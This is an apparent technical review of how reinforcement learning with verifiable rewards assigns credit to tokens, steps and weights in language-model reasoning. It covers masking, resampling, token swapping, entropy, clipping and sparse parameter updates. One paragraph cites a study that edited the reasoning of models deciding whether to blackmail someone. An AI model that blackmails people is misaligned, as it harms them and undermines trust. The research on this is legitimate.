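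On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, the method brought no consistent gain. Its best checkpoint solved 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for DAPO. The researchers' more convincing explanation is that the span detector looked for arithmetic and missed loops, conditions and function calls. They also suggest that no single span has a large effect because a program's correctness depends on many parts at once. This is doubtful, because if every part is necessary, removing any one of them should break the program.

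### Masking single tokens

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, masked one token at a time and scored how much this changed the model's distribution over final answers. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the score is I, masking the token can change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(I/2), so a score of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. A high score does not guarantee a large effect on success, because masking may only shift probability from one wrong answer to another.

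This method needs a forward pass for every token, and it made training updates take 4.2 times as long as with GRPO. A faster version adds a little random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the response's tokens inside the model. It then calculates how sensitive the resulting change in the answer is to each embedding. This takes one backward pass, and updates took 1.4 times as long as with GRPO.

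The second version also uses a gradient, but a different one from that used in policy-gradient training. Unlike the score, it measures how the token, once written, affects the answer, so it can be large even for a token that had high probability.

Both versions give high-scoring tokens more credit and low-scoring tokens less, while keeping the average weight at 1. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks. For the two larger models, the averages include the share of problems solved within 32 attempts.

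| Model | GRPO | Random weights | Entropy weights | Gradient version | Masking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3% | 51.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3% | 56.8% | 57.9% | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8% | 47.8% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 49.7% |

Li and colleagues then compared their scores with a forced replacement test. They replaced each token of a correct solution with the model's second choice, let the model finish, and called the token decisive if the answer became wrong. Both scores found more of the decisive tokens than entropy did, no matter how many top-ranked tokens the researchers counted. So some decisive tokens were not among the most uncertain ones. The comparison does not show how many of them the model was confident about, and where the model is very confident, its second choice may be nonsense.

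### Resampling sentences and blocking attention

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of whole sentences in 20 long solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its methods gave different results for which sentences matter.

In one test, the researchers interrupted the model before and after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Sentences that carried out calculations changed the answers most. In another, they sampled 100 continuations from before each sentence and 100 from after it, then compared the answers, leaving out continuations that replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning. Here, sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step had larger effects than calculations.

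A calculation often follows from an earlier plan, so the model writes much the same calculation when resampled. Resampled plans and doubts differed in meaning from the originals more often. The sentences with the largest effects under resampling were therefore mostly those where the model was uncertain what to write, while those with the largest effects on immediate answers were more predictable. Resampling is least reliable for confident sentences, because fewer than ten of the 100 new versions may differ in meaning.

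The researchers also blocked all attention from later tokens to a sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. They did not sort these effects by confidence. The effects correlated weakly with those found by resampling, at 0.20 on average, but the correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

### Deleting text by its entropy

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ranked the sentences in six models' solutions by average entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain, then kept only some of them and made the model answer from what remained. On AIME 2025, keeping the most uncertain sentences worked worse than keeping random ones for all six models. Keeping the most confident sentences worked about as well as keeping random ones for four models and clearly worse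 for the other two.

The results differed for single tokens. In mathematics, keeping the highest-confidence tokens usually beat keeping random ones, but only because those tokens included most of the numbers. Without the numbers, high-confidence tokens did worse than random ones. On science questions, they had no advantage. So some high-confidence tokens are indispensable, but confidence alone is not enough to identify them.

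This experiment measured what a model has to read to state the answer, which may differ from what it needed to work the answer out. The researchers kept 10% to 20% of the tokens, chosen mainly for their digits, and restored the internal activations those tokens had in the full text. This was almost enough to reach the original accuracy on AIME 2025. The restored activations can carry information from the deleted text, so the deleted steps may still have been necessary.

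### How removal tests can mislead

Padding rarely or never appears in the middle of a solution during training, so masking a step may disrupt the model's predictions. Some of the fall in the answer's probability could come from this disruption rather than from the missing information. This might explain why the filler line in the mango problem scored so high. Both teams that used padding acknowledge this limitation.

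Artificial changes can also have too little effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or copied from other responses had no visible effect on the surrounding text in about a quarter of cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model itself had produced at that point.

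If the model regenerates the later text, it may restore the idea that the researchers removed. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the response. Sentences that set out a plan were hard to eliminate, but eliminating them had a larger effect than eliminating other types. A single round of resampling had shown little difference between types. However, responses in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways, which could account for part of the effect.

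Removing one step at a time also fails to divide credit when steps depend on each other. Suppose a model's success rate is 0.9 when three steps are all present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of them lowers the success rate by 0.9, so the three effects add up to 2.7. Suppose instead that either of two steps is enough for the answer. Removing one has no effect, but removing both lowers the success rate by 0.9. Testing every combination would solve both problems, but ten steps have 1,024 combinations.

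### Whether reliable steps need more credit

A step can have a large removal effect without needing more training. The removal effect measures what the model would lose without the step, but training can only improve the cases where the step fails, which at A are one in 100. Giving the step extra credit would mostly raise the probability of an already likely choice, which could reduce exploration elsewhere.

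Li and colleagues found that extra credit for high-effect tokens can do harm. When they only increased weights, training became unstable, and accuracy on MATH500 was 61.3%, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. Only suppressing weights also did worse than GRPO, at 70.1%, while a balanced setting reached 78.1%. These results depend heavily on how the method sets the weights, so they don't show that confident steps in particular should get less credit.

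The argument for more training is strongest in long solutions, where small failure rates compound. If a solution needs 100 steps and each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the solution succeeds 37% of the time. Raising each probability to 0.999 increases this to 90%. At 0.99, the expected gradient for each step is just 0.0037. But if the same logit controls all 100 steps, their gradients sum to 0.37, about 29 times the expected credit at B, the uncertain choice with a small effect. The ordinary policy gradient can therefore give a reliable step substantial credit when the model uses it often.

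Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, provide some evidence that models can benefit from training on steps they already take. They collected correct solutions that a model generated by always picking its most likely token. They then replaced each token with the second most likely one and, separately, the third, and let the model finish the solution each time. They called a token critical if both replacements led to wrong answers. Usually, fewer than 12% of tokens were critical.

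They then trained the model on its own correct solutions, with supervised learning on only the critical tokens. Qwen2.5-7B started at an average of 48.3% on eleven mathematics benchmarks. It reached 59.2% after this training, 55.4% after training on the same number of high-entropy tokens, and 52.8% after training on all tokens. Training on critical tokens also gave the best average for the other four models, although on Llama3.1-8B its lead over training on all tokens was only half a percentage point.

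Every critical token was already the model's first choice, so the gains came from making those choices more likely. But a first choice can have a probability of only 0.5, and supervised gradients are also small at confident positions, so the improvement may have come mainly from critical tokens that were still uncertain.

In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) moved credit in a similar direction without removing anything. They recalculated each token's probability after telling the model that its solution was excellent, and again after telling it that the solution was terrible. The probabilities of words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" changed most, while those of digits and operators barely changed. They then gave the sensitive tokens less credit and the other tokens more, which improved on GRPO in long mathematical solutions. This probably shifted credit towards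 calculations, but they did not measure whether those calculations were necessary.

Reliable steps may also need some training to stay reliable, but the ordinary gradient already counteracts spillover from other tokens. Extra credit makes the most sense for steps that have large removal effects and still fail often enough to matter. None of these training experiments separates such steps from those that almost never fail.

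## Swapping tokens between a model before and after training

Removing or replacing part of a response can show what the answer depends on, but not which choices training changed. To find those choices, researchers give the same text to a model before and after RLVR and compare their next-token predictions. They can then let one model choose some of the tokens in the other's response and measure how accuracy changes.

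*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, did both with Qwen2.5-32B. It compared the base model with versions trained by DAPO and by SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that keeps the policy closer to where it started. The study used problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 32 responses per problem.

### How many predictions changed

The study measures the difference between two predictions with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. Let P be the base model's next-token distribution, Q the trained model's, and M the average of the two. Then

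JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

where both sums run over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or 0.693, when they have no token in common. If training raises one of two options from 0.25 to 0.75, for example, the JS divergence is 0.13.

In text written by the trained models, more than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Divergence was largest on average at the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. The same word could appear at both changed and unchanged positions. For example, "the" was among the most frequent words at changed positions, but most of its occurrences were at positions that had barely changed.

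Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's predictions far more than DAPO did. Meng and colleagues trained the same base model on 42,000 solutions from a public dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and divergence was higher throughout the responses. Fine-tuning therefore does not always leave most predictions unchanged. But the supervised model was trained on another model's writing, while the DAPO model was trained on its own, so the difference may be due as much to the training text as to the form of the update.

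These figures also depend on how the models sampled. At each position, each model sampled only from its most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, and Meng and colleagues computed most divergences on these shortened distributions. If both models give the same token a probability of at least 0.7, the divergence is exactly zero, even if that probability fell from 0.99 to 0.71. But the change from 0.25 to 0.75 counts as the maximum, 0.693, because each shortened distribution contains a single, different token. *Sparse but Critical* reports that changes were similarly sparse on estimates of the full distributions, so the shortening did not create the pattern.

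Shortening the distributions hides one kind of improvement. If training raised the probability of the right option at A, the confident choice that decides the outcome, from 0.99 to 0.999, the divergence between the full distributions would be only 0.002. With the shortened distributions, neither model would ever choose wrongly there. The experiments therefore can't show whether training made reliable steps more reliable, which matters in long solutions sampled from the full distributions.

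### Inserting one model's choices into the other's text

In the swapping experiments, one model writes the response and the other intervenes. Both models predict each next token, and if the JS divergence between their predictions exceeds a threshold, the intervening model samples the token. Otherwise, the writing model does. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B were between 0.03 and 0.1. Meng and colleagues also limited the number of interventions, and the writing model finished the response alone once it reached that limit.

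The table shows how many interventions it took for accuracy to roughly reach the other model's level. Both models often draw the same token, so the table counts only interventions that changed the token.

| Training | Test | Choices inserted | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | Trained into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
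| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | Base into trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | Trained into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | Base into trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | Trained into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | Base into trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | Trained into base | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
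| DAPO | AIME 2025 | Base into trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

Swapping a small share of tokens was enough to produce the gain from training or to erase it. The tokens inserted from the base model mostly made sense in context, but the solutions still failed.

Part of this result follows from the method itself. If the threshold were zero, the trained model would choose the token wherever the two predictions differed, so the mixed text would be the trained model's own. A low threshold comes close to this. Matching the trained model's accuracy therefore shows mainly that the many small differences below the threshold matter little, not that each change above it matters a lot.

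Varying the limit on interventions gives a better idea of individual effects. The difference in accuracy between k − 1 and k interventions is the average effect of letting the trained model choose at the k-th such position, with the base model finishing the response either way. These differences add up to the whole gain. For DAPO on AIME 2024, a gain of about 36 percentage points over 280 changed tokens averages 0.13 points per token. For SimpleRL, the average is about 0.44. Both are much smaller than the 5-point effect at B, the uncertain choice that hardly matters.

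Accuracy rose smoothly as the number of interventions grew, which suggests that the average isn't hiding a few tokens with large effects among many with none. The changed positions can fairly be called "critical" as a group, though most of them probably aren't critical individually.

### Which tokens, and in which places

As a control, Meng and colleagues swapped in tokens from the DAPO-trained model at random positions on AIME 2024, and accuracy rose only slowly. The control is weak because the two models agree at most positions, so most random swaps changed nothing. It confirms that the gain comes from positions where the models differ, but it does not show that token choices matter more where the divergence is larger.

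*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a stronger control. The models always wrote their most likely token, and the researchers replaced the base model's choice with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, which affected 1% to 4% of tokens. Accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's exactly, because this procedure reproduces the trained model's text word for word. But when the researchers inserted a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens at the same positions, accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. The improvement therefore depends on which tokens are inserted, not just on changing the base model's output at those positions.

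*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) instead varied which positions were replaced, using a base model and a stronger reasoning model. Replacing the same number of tokens at the beginning of the response improved on the base model, but early position alone did not explain the gain from replacing tokens where the models disagreed.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed controls in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They sampled tokens from the base model except where the base and trained models' most likely tokens differed. In those places, which made up about 4% of the text, they used the trained model's token.

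| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same beginning, base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at the points of disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model's usual opening word accounts for 3.2 of the 8.4 points gained by swapping, a far larger effect than the average swap in the other study. At the later disagreements, choosing the most likely token instead of sampling adds 1.5 points, and choosing the trained model's token adds 3.7. These shares could differ if the changes were made in another order, since a later choice may help only after a certain opening.

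In successful responses to problems the base model had never solved, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Only a small minority were words such as "Wait", and a rule that forced "Wait" at fixed kinds of position cut accuracy to 4.5%. Swapping also nearly doubled the length of responses, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The effect of a few swapped tokens therefore includes everything the base model writes differently after them.

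For a given number of swaps on AIME 2024, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that selecting positions by the change in a token's log-probability recovered the most accuracy, followed by divergence and then entropy. Selecting by entropy chose more connecting words such as "thus", while the other two measures led to more mathematical terms. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, however, using entropy to choose where to intervene came close to correcting every disagreement, so entropy's disadvantage varies with the models and the rule used.

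Meng and colleagues also used divergence while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, adjusting each token's advantage by at most 15% according to how far its probability had moved in the latest updates. Over three runs per setting, the average score rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when tokens that had moved a lot got more weight, and to 44.9% when they got less. If opposite adjustments help equally, the gains aren't evidence that the changed tokens were the right ones to train on.

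### Confident predictions that training overturned

The base model had usually been confident at positions where training barely changed the prediction. The two training methods differed in where they made substantial changes, defined as a JS divergence above 0.1. SimpleRL made them mostly at positions where the base model had been uncertain, which is consistent with the small gradient expected at confident positions. DAPO made them across a wide range of entropies, including at many positions where the base model had been confident.

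This can be reconciled with the finding by Wang and colleagues, who also used DAPO, that entropy changed little at positions that were confident from the start. Confident positions are so common that changes at a small fraction of them can make up a large part of all changes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 positions are confident, and training changes the predictions at 5% of those and 60% of the others. Then 95% of the confident predictions stay the same, but 40 of the 160 changes, or a quarter, are at confident positions.

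DAPO and SimpleRL differ in several ways, including their training problems, so Meng and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data, once with the usual upper clipping limit of 1.28 and once with 1.2. Training with the higher limit changed the model's predictions at more positions, and a larger share of the substantial changes overturned confident predictions. With the lower limit, the changes were mainly where the base model had been uncertain, but the largest changes were bigger than those with the higher limit, and the trained model ended up more confident.

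The upper limit therefore affects where changes occur, at least in this pair of runs. The overturned confident predictions may have contributed to DAPO's larger gain on the 32B model, but no result in the study isolates their effect on accuracy. The swapping experiments selected positions by divergence alone and never swapped confident and uncertain positions separately.

Another limitation is that both models are run on text generated by the trained model, so the base model may be confident about the next word in a passage it would almost never have generated. Such passages would have appeared in training only after the policy had begun to change, when it may have been less confident.

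### Changes among existing candidates

Even the substantial changes rarely promoted a token that was improbable under the base model. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. At about 30%, it was already the base model's top token, and only its probability had changed. The base model had given the trained model's top token a probability below 0.01 at about 5% of these positions under DAPO and almost none under SimpleRL.

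Training thus mostly reordered likely candidates. In the two 7B runs, the higher clipping limit led to more reordering among the top few tokens. It also led to very unlikely tokens being promoted more often, though this remained rare.

These numbers also show that "confident" in this study seldom means the extreme saturation at which recovery is slowest. In the earlier calculation with exact gradients, raising the better option to 0.5 takes more than four times as long from 0.01 as from 0.05, so we would expect training to overturn far fewer of the more confident predictions. (Very unlikely tokens are also usually bad ones, which would produce the same pattern.)

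Supervised gradients stay large when the correct token is unlikely. Consistent with this, the supervised model promoted tokens with low probability under the base model more often than the DAPO model did.

Reordering can still change a model a lot, since hundreds of small changes add up within one response. But reordering fits the results when models have many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

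### How a small expected gradient can change a confident choice

Where the model is confident, most of the expected gradient comes from the rare samples of the other option, so the practical effect depends on how often that option is sampled. Each step of the 7B training used 512 problems with 16 responses to each. If every response contains the same choice, such as how to open a solution, an option with probability 0.01 appears about 82 times per step. If the choice arises in only one problem, that option appears at least once in only 15% of the steps that include the problem. Training should therefore overturn general habits more easily than confident errors specific to one problem, though Meng and colleagues did not test this.

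Clipping limits how much the policy can learn from a rare success. *DAPO* reports that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. But raising that limit from 1.2 to 1.28 does not by itself let a token's probability rise much faster. If every batch raised the probability exactly to the limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches at 1.2 and 16 at 1.28.

The released updates also seem to come mostly from uncertain positions, which would not directly explain the result. *DLER* (2025), a study of training models to give shorter answers, found that the tokens stopped by the upper limit were low-probability tokens at high-entropy positions. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that even DAPO's higher limit stopped tokens more often as entropy rose.

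A higher clipping limit more plausibly acts indirectly. *POPE* (2026), a paper on learning from hard problems, suggests that it lets rare successes take probability from previously likely tokens before the policy has fully learned the alternative. This flattens the distribution. If confidence at a position falls from 0.99 to 0.95, p(1−p) rises almost fivefold, and the model samples the alternative five times as often. This would explain why the run with the higher limit kept more entropy and overturned more confident predictions. The clipping comparison fits this account, but it measured only the effect of the limit, not the steps in between.

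DAPO also drops the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, which is largest at positions where the base model is confident. If the penalty is the KL divergence of the new policy from the base model, a common choice, then raising an option's probability to 0.9 gives a penalty of 3.8 if the base model gave it 0.01, but only 0.55 if the base model gave it 0.4. The missing penalty may therefore explain some of the difference between DAPO and SimpleRL, but it can't explain the difference between the two 7B runs, since neither used a penalty.

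Small updates also accumulate. The 7B run took 200 steps with 16 updates each, and the JS divergence from the base model grew throughout, fastest at the positions that had changed most. A confident choice would follow this pattern if it changed slowly at first and then faster as the policy became less certain. But Meng and colleagues tracked all positions together, so they did not observe this at confident positions specifically. The set of changed positions also approached the final set fastest near the end of training, which is partly inevitable because the last checkpoint defines the final set.

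Finally, a confident prediction can change through spillover from updates to other tokens, without any useful update of its own. A model that learns to write "Wait" after a doubtful calculation may begin to write it after calculations where the base model would almost always have written "So". Meng and colleagues did not test this either. A test could train the model with the entropy mask, which blocks direct updates wherever the current policy is confident, and count how many confident base-model predictions still change. Spillover could make a position uncertain enough for the mask to allow direct updates there, so the researchers would also have to record when each prediction first began to change.

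## Which internal computations the updates change

Each weight's update sums contributions from many tokens. We have to trace the score back from the logits into the network to see which internal computations a policy gradient strengthens.

### From a token to a weight

The chain rule gives the change in a single weight θ:

change in θ = α × Σ_t advantage_t × Σ_j score_t,j × ∂z_t,j/∂θ

The first sum runs over the tokens in the batch and the second over the vocabulary. The last factor measures how sensitive token j's logit at position t is to the weight. When the model assigns nearly all its probability to one token and then samples it, every entry of the score is close to zero, so that token adds almost nothing to the weight's gradient, no matter how much the prediction depended on the weight.

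Suppose one response contains both A, the confident choice, and B, the uncertain one. The model fails if it chooses Y at A. After choosing X at A, it succeeds 52.5% of the time if it chooses X at B and 47.5% of the time if it chooses Y. A single feature, a pattern of activity in the network, supports X at both positions, and a single weight, g, sets its strength. At g = 1, the feature adds 4.6 to z, the logit of X minus the logit of Y. At A, this raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.99. At B, other parts of the network subtract 4.6 from z, so the feature raises the probability of X from 0.01 to 0.5.

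| Position | Loss of success without the feature there | Update to g from a typical success | Average update to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.5 points | +0.023 | 0.023 |
| B | 2.4 points | +1.16 or −1.16 | 0.057 |

The feature contributes ten times as much to success at A as at B, yet B accounts for about 98% of the update from a typical successful response. That share depends only on the two scores, so it would be the same if B decided the outcome and A made no difference. Over many responses, the positive and negative updates at B mostly cancel, and B's share of the average update falls to 71%. B's share of the average would be about 96% if both choices had the same replacement effect.

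The average update reflects only the effect of a small change in g. At A, making the feature slightly stronger barely increases expected reward, although removing the feature would greatly reduce it.

A feature that supports only saturated choices gets little direct reinforcement, but a small gradient does not erase it. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also does little to erase it at the usual settings. With a learning rate of one millionth and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink a weight by 0.01%.

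Updates made for other tokens can still alter the feature. Suppose Y is the better option at B, so the feature helps at A but slightly hurts at B. The average update then lowers g. As g falls, the model becomes less certain at A and the gradient there grows, until the updates from A and B balance at g of about 0.83. The feature still helps at A, but training on the minor choice at B has doubled the error rate at A from 1% to about 2%.

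A computation at a low-entropy position, where the model puts nearly all of its probability on one token, may also receive credit from later tokens. The model uses attention to draw on internal activity from earlier positions when it computes later tokens, and the gradient follows the same path back. Some computations at low-entropy positions may therefore still get large updates.

### Token entropy and internal certainty

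Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the model's internal computations. Suppose a model has settled on a proof by induction but is equally likely to begin with "We" or "Let's". The entropy is high, although the plan is fixed. If the feature that represents induction raises both logits equally, the score's entries of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, and the feature gets no update from that token.

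A token can also be predictable before the model has chosen between methods. If two competing methods both begin with "First", the model can write that word with confidence while its internal activity supports both methods about equally. The text doesn't show the choice, and the gradient can't favour one method over the other, until the wording diverges.

Li and colleagues, who ran the experiments on random fifths of tokens, measured a different internal property, attention entropy. It is high when a layer spreads its attention over many earlier tokens rather than concentrating on a few. Its correlation with next-token entropy was only −0.19 over 97,995 response tokens. This weak correlation shows that a predictable token can draw on information from many places, though attention entropy does not measure certainty either.

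Training on the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy was unstable, and five of eight runs collapsed. The gradients from these tokens were often large but pointed in different directions from the full update. So a token with a large gradient may contribute little to the direction of the full update.

### Execution first, then planning

If gradients shrink as choices become confident, learning should shift from skills the model has already learned to choices that are still open. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this shift in language models and vision-language models. The paper divides tokens into planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which are all the rest, including calculations and formatting.

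To find planning phrases, they collected sequences of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the fifth of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They then tracked several measures during training:

- Relative perplexity is perplexity as a proportion of its value at the start of training. For execution tokens it fell sharply at first and then levelled off.
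- Token entropy was lower for execution tokens than for planning tokens and also fell early.
- Semantic entropy measures how evenly the model uses different planning phrases. It rose steadily in the Qwen models, and in Llama it began to rise later. Accuracy and response length rose with it.
- The variety of execution phrases after a given planning phrase stayed roughly constant.

In stronger models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the early phase was short or absent. This would make sense if those models could already carry out routine steps reliably.

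These measures show that the model became more confident in execution, but they don't measure accuracy. To examine accuracy, Wang, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the cause of each failed response. Planning errors fell more than other errors in every model shown. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, other errors did not fall at all, although the model had become more confident in its execution tokens. The researchers suggest that better execution could not make up for a bad plan. Alternatively, better plans may have let more responses get far enough to fail on a calculation.

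Execution errors may also still limit success after the shift to planning. Once the model assigns execution tokens probabilities near 1, their gradients shrink even if the remaining errors cause many failures, as happens when small error rates compound over a long solution.

HICRA, which was based on these findings, modifies GRPO by adding a fifth of the advantage's absolute value to the advantage of every planning token. This increases the credit these tokens receive in successes and reduces their penalties in failures. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, HICRA beat GRPO by 4.1 points on Qwen3-4B-Base but by only 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It differs from weighting tokens by entropy because most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The rest often reflected different wordings or ways to write a calculation.

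### Why so few weights seem to change

A change in how often a model uses planning phrases does not identify the weights responsible. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights appeared unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

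Nearly all layers had similar shares of the changed weights. The changes to each weight matrix were nearly full-rank, which means they were not confined to a few directions. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in a run with a different random seed, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated training while updating only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this with DPO, which learns from preferred and rejected responses, and with PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps. All the final weights were within 0.0001 of those from full training. With PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the fully trained one scored 69.8%. But they needed a full training run to choose these weights, so the result does not show that updating any small set of weights would have worked.

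They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model would itself be likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own correct responses left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on less familiar text left about 7% to 8% unchanged. This is consistent with likely tokens having small scores, but the experiments varied the source of the text, not the confidence of individual predictions.

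Zhu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) that numerical precision accounts for much of the apparent sparsity of the updates. The models store weights in bfloat16, a format whose possible values are farther apart for larger weights. Near 0.01 they are about 0.00006 apart, so an optimiser that moves such a weight by a millionth per step needs about 30 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. The fixed tolerance used to decide whether a weight has changed adds another error, because a weight near 0.001 can move to the next possible value, 0.0000076 away, and still count as unchanged.

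Zhu and colleagues used a test suited to bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights had not changed after reinforcement learning. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, so a stored weight that didn't change may still have had a nonzero gradient. The software they examined also keeps more precise values during training, which lets small updates accumulate. *Sparsity Curse (2026)*, a later study, found that more weights changed as training continued.

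Different runs change the same weights, and precision does not explain why. Zhu and colleagues argue that each update stays close to the current policy, and that the pretrained network's structure steers the update away from the weights that matter most to the network's main directions of computation. To test the role of this structure, they rotated or rearranged parts of two layers without changing the model's function. The overlap between runs fell to chance level in those layers but remained high in the others.

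This is good evidence that the pretrained network influences which weights the updates change. It does not link those weights to confident or uncertain tokens. We also cannot infer how many computations changed from the number of changed weights, because small changes throughout a network can alter many computations slightly or one computation a great deal.

### More policy change without more parameter movement

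How far the parameters move is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with CreditFilter, their method for giving more weight to uncertain tokens within each response. They trained each of three checkpoints from a CreditFilter run for five more steps, once with CreditFilter's token weights and once with equal weights. They measured the KL divergence between the old and new policies on text from the old policy, and the straight-line distance between the old and new parameters.

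| Starting checkpoint | KL, CreditFilter | KL, equal weights | KL ratio | Parameter movement, CreditFilter | Parameter movement, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 250 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 1.9 | 0.284 | 0.535 |
| Step 275 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 0.264 | 0.383 |
| Step 300 | 0.153 | 0.067 | 2.3 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| DAPO run, step 300 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.86 | 0.198 | 0.250 |

At the three CreditFilter checkpoints, favouring uncertain tokens changed the policy 1.4 to 2.3 times as much without moving the parameters farther. At the DAPO checkpoint, which served as a control, the policy changed slightly less, but the parameters also moved less. For small steps, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance the parameters move. After adjusting for this distance, the CreditFilter update changed the policy 1.4 times as much even at the control checkpoint, and 2 to 7 times as much at the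 others.

The extra change extended beyond the tokens that received most credit. The most uncertain fifth of tokens accounted for 24% to 36% of the policy change under CreditFilter, compared with 29% to 37% under equal weights. At two checkpoints, the relative increase was largest in the less uncertain half of tokens. We would expect this if updates for uncertain tokens change features that other tokens also use.

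The result may not extend to fully saturated choices. Average entropy at the three checkpoints was between 1.9 and 3.25, so even tokens in the lower half may have been fairly uncertain. More policy change is not necessarily better. Zhao and colleagues also did not trace the change to particular features.

### Circuits before and after training

Researchers locate such changes by looking for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together perform a task. One kind of component is the attention head, which gathers information from earlier tokens. *Thinking Sparks! (2025)* identified circuits after every 100 steps of GRPO training. Attention heads entered and left the circuits during training, and the final set was small and overlapped little with the heads that emerged after supervised fine-tuning. Strengthening the heads from one early circuit by 30% raised accuracy on MATH from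 56% to 60% but lowered it on AIME 2024, so heads that help with one kind of problem can hinder another.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry (2025)* compared several models before and after training. After training, existing connections inside the models were more strongly active on mathematics problems, and their patterns of activity were more varied. The comparison does not show which connections caused the improvement in the answers.

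Stronger internal activity can also have little effect on behaviour. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation? (2026)* examined a model trained with GRPO to play a board game with X and O. Training changed which information dominated the model's internal activity, but the basic facts about the board could already be read perfectly from that activity before training. Changing the middle-layer activity that represented whose turn it was did not by itself determine the next move. Board information became decisive only in later layers.

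*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints. The model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta also trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity, to detect planted errors in reasoning. The probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their scores did not clearly improve as the model trained.

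Bangera and Gupta conclude that training made the model use its best existing reasoning more often. That is plausible, but a probe measures only what information is available, and a model could use the same information better without making it easier for a probe to decode. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts also rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so the results do not rule out a small gain in capability.

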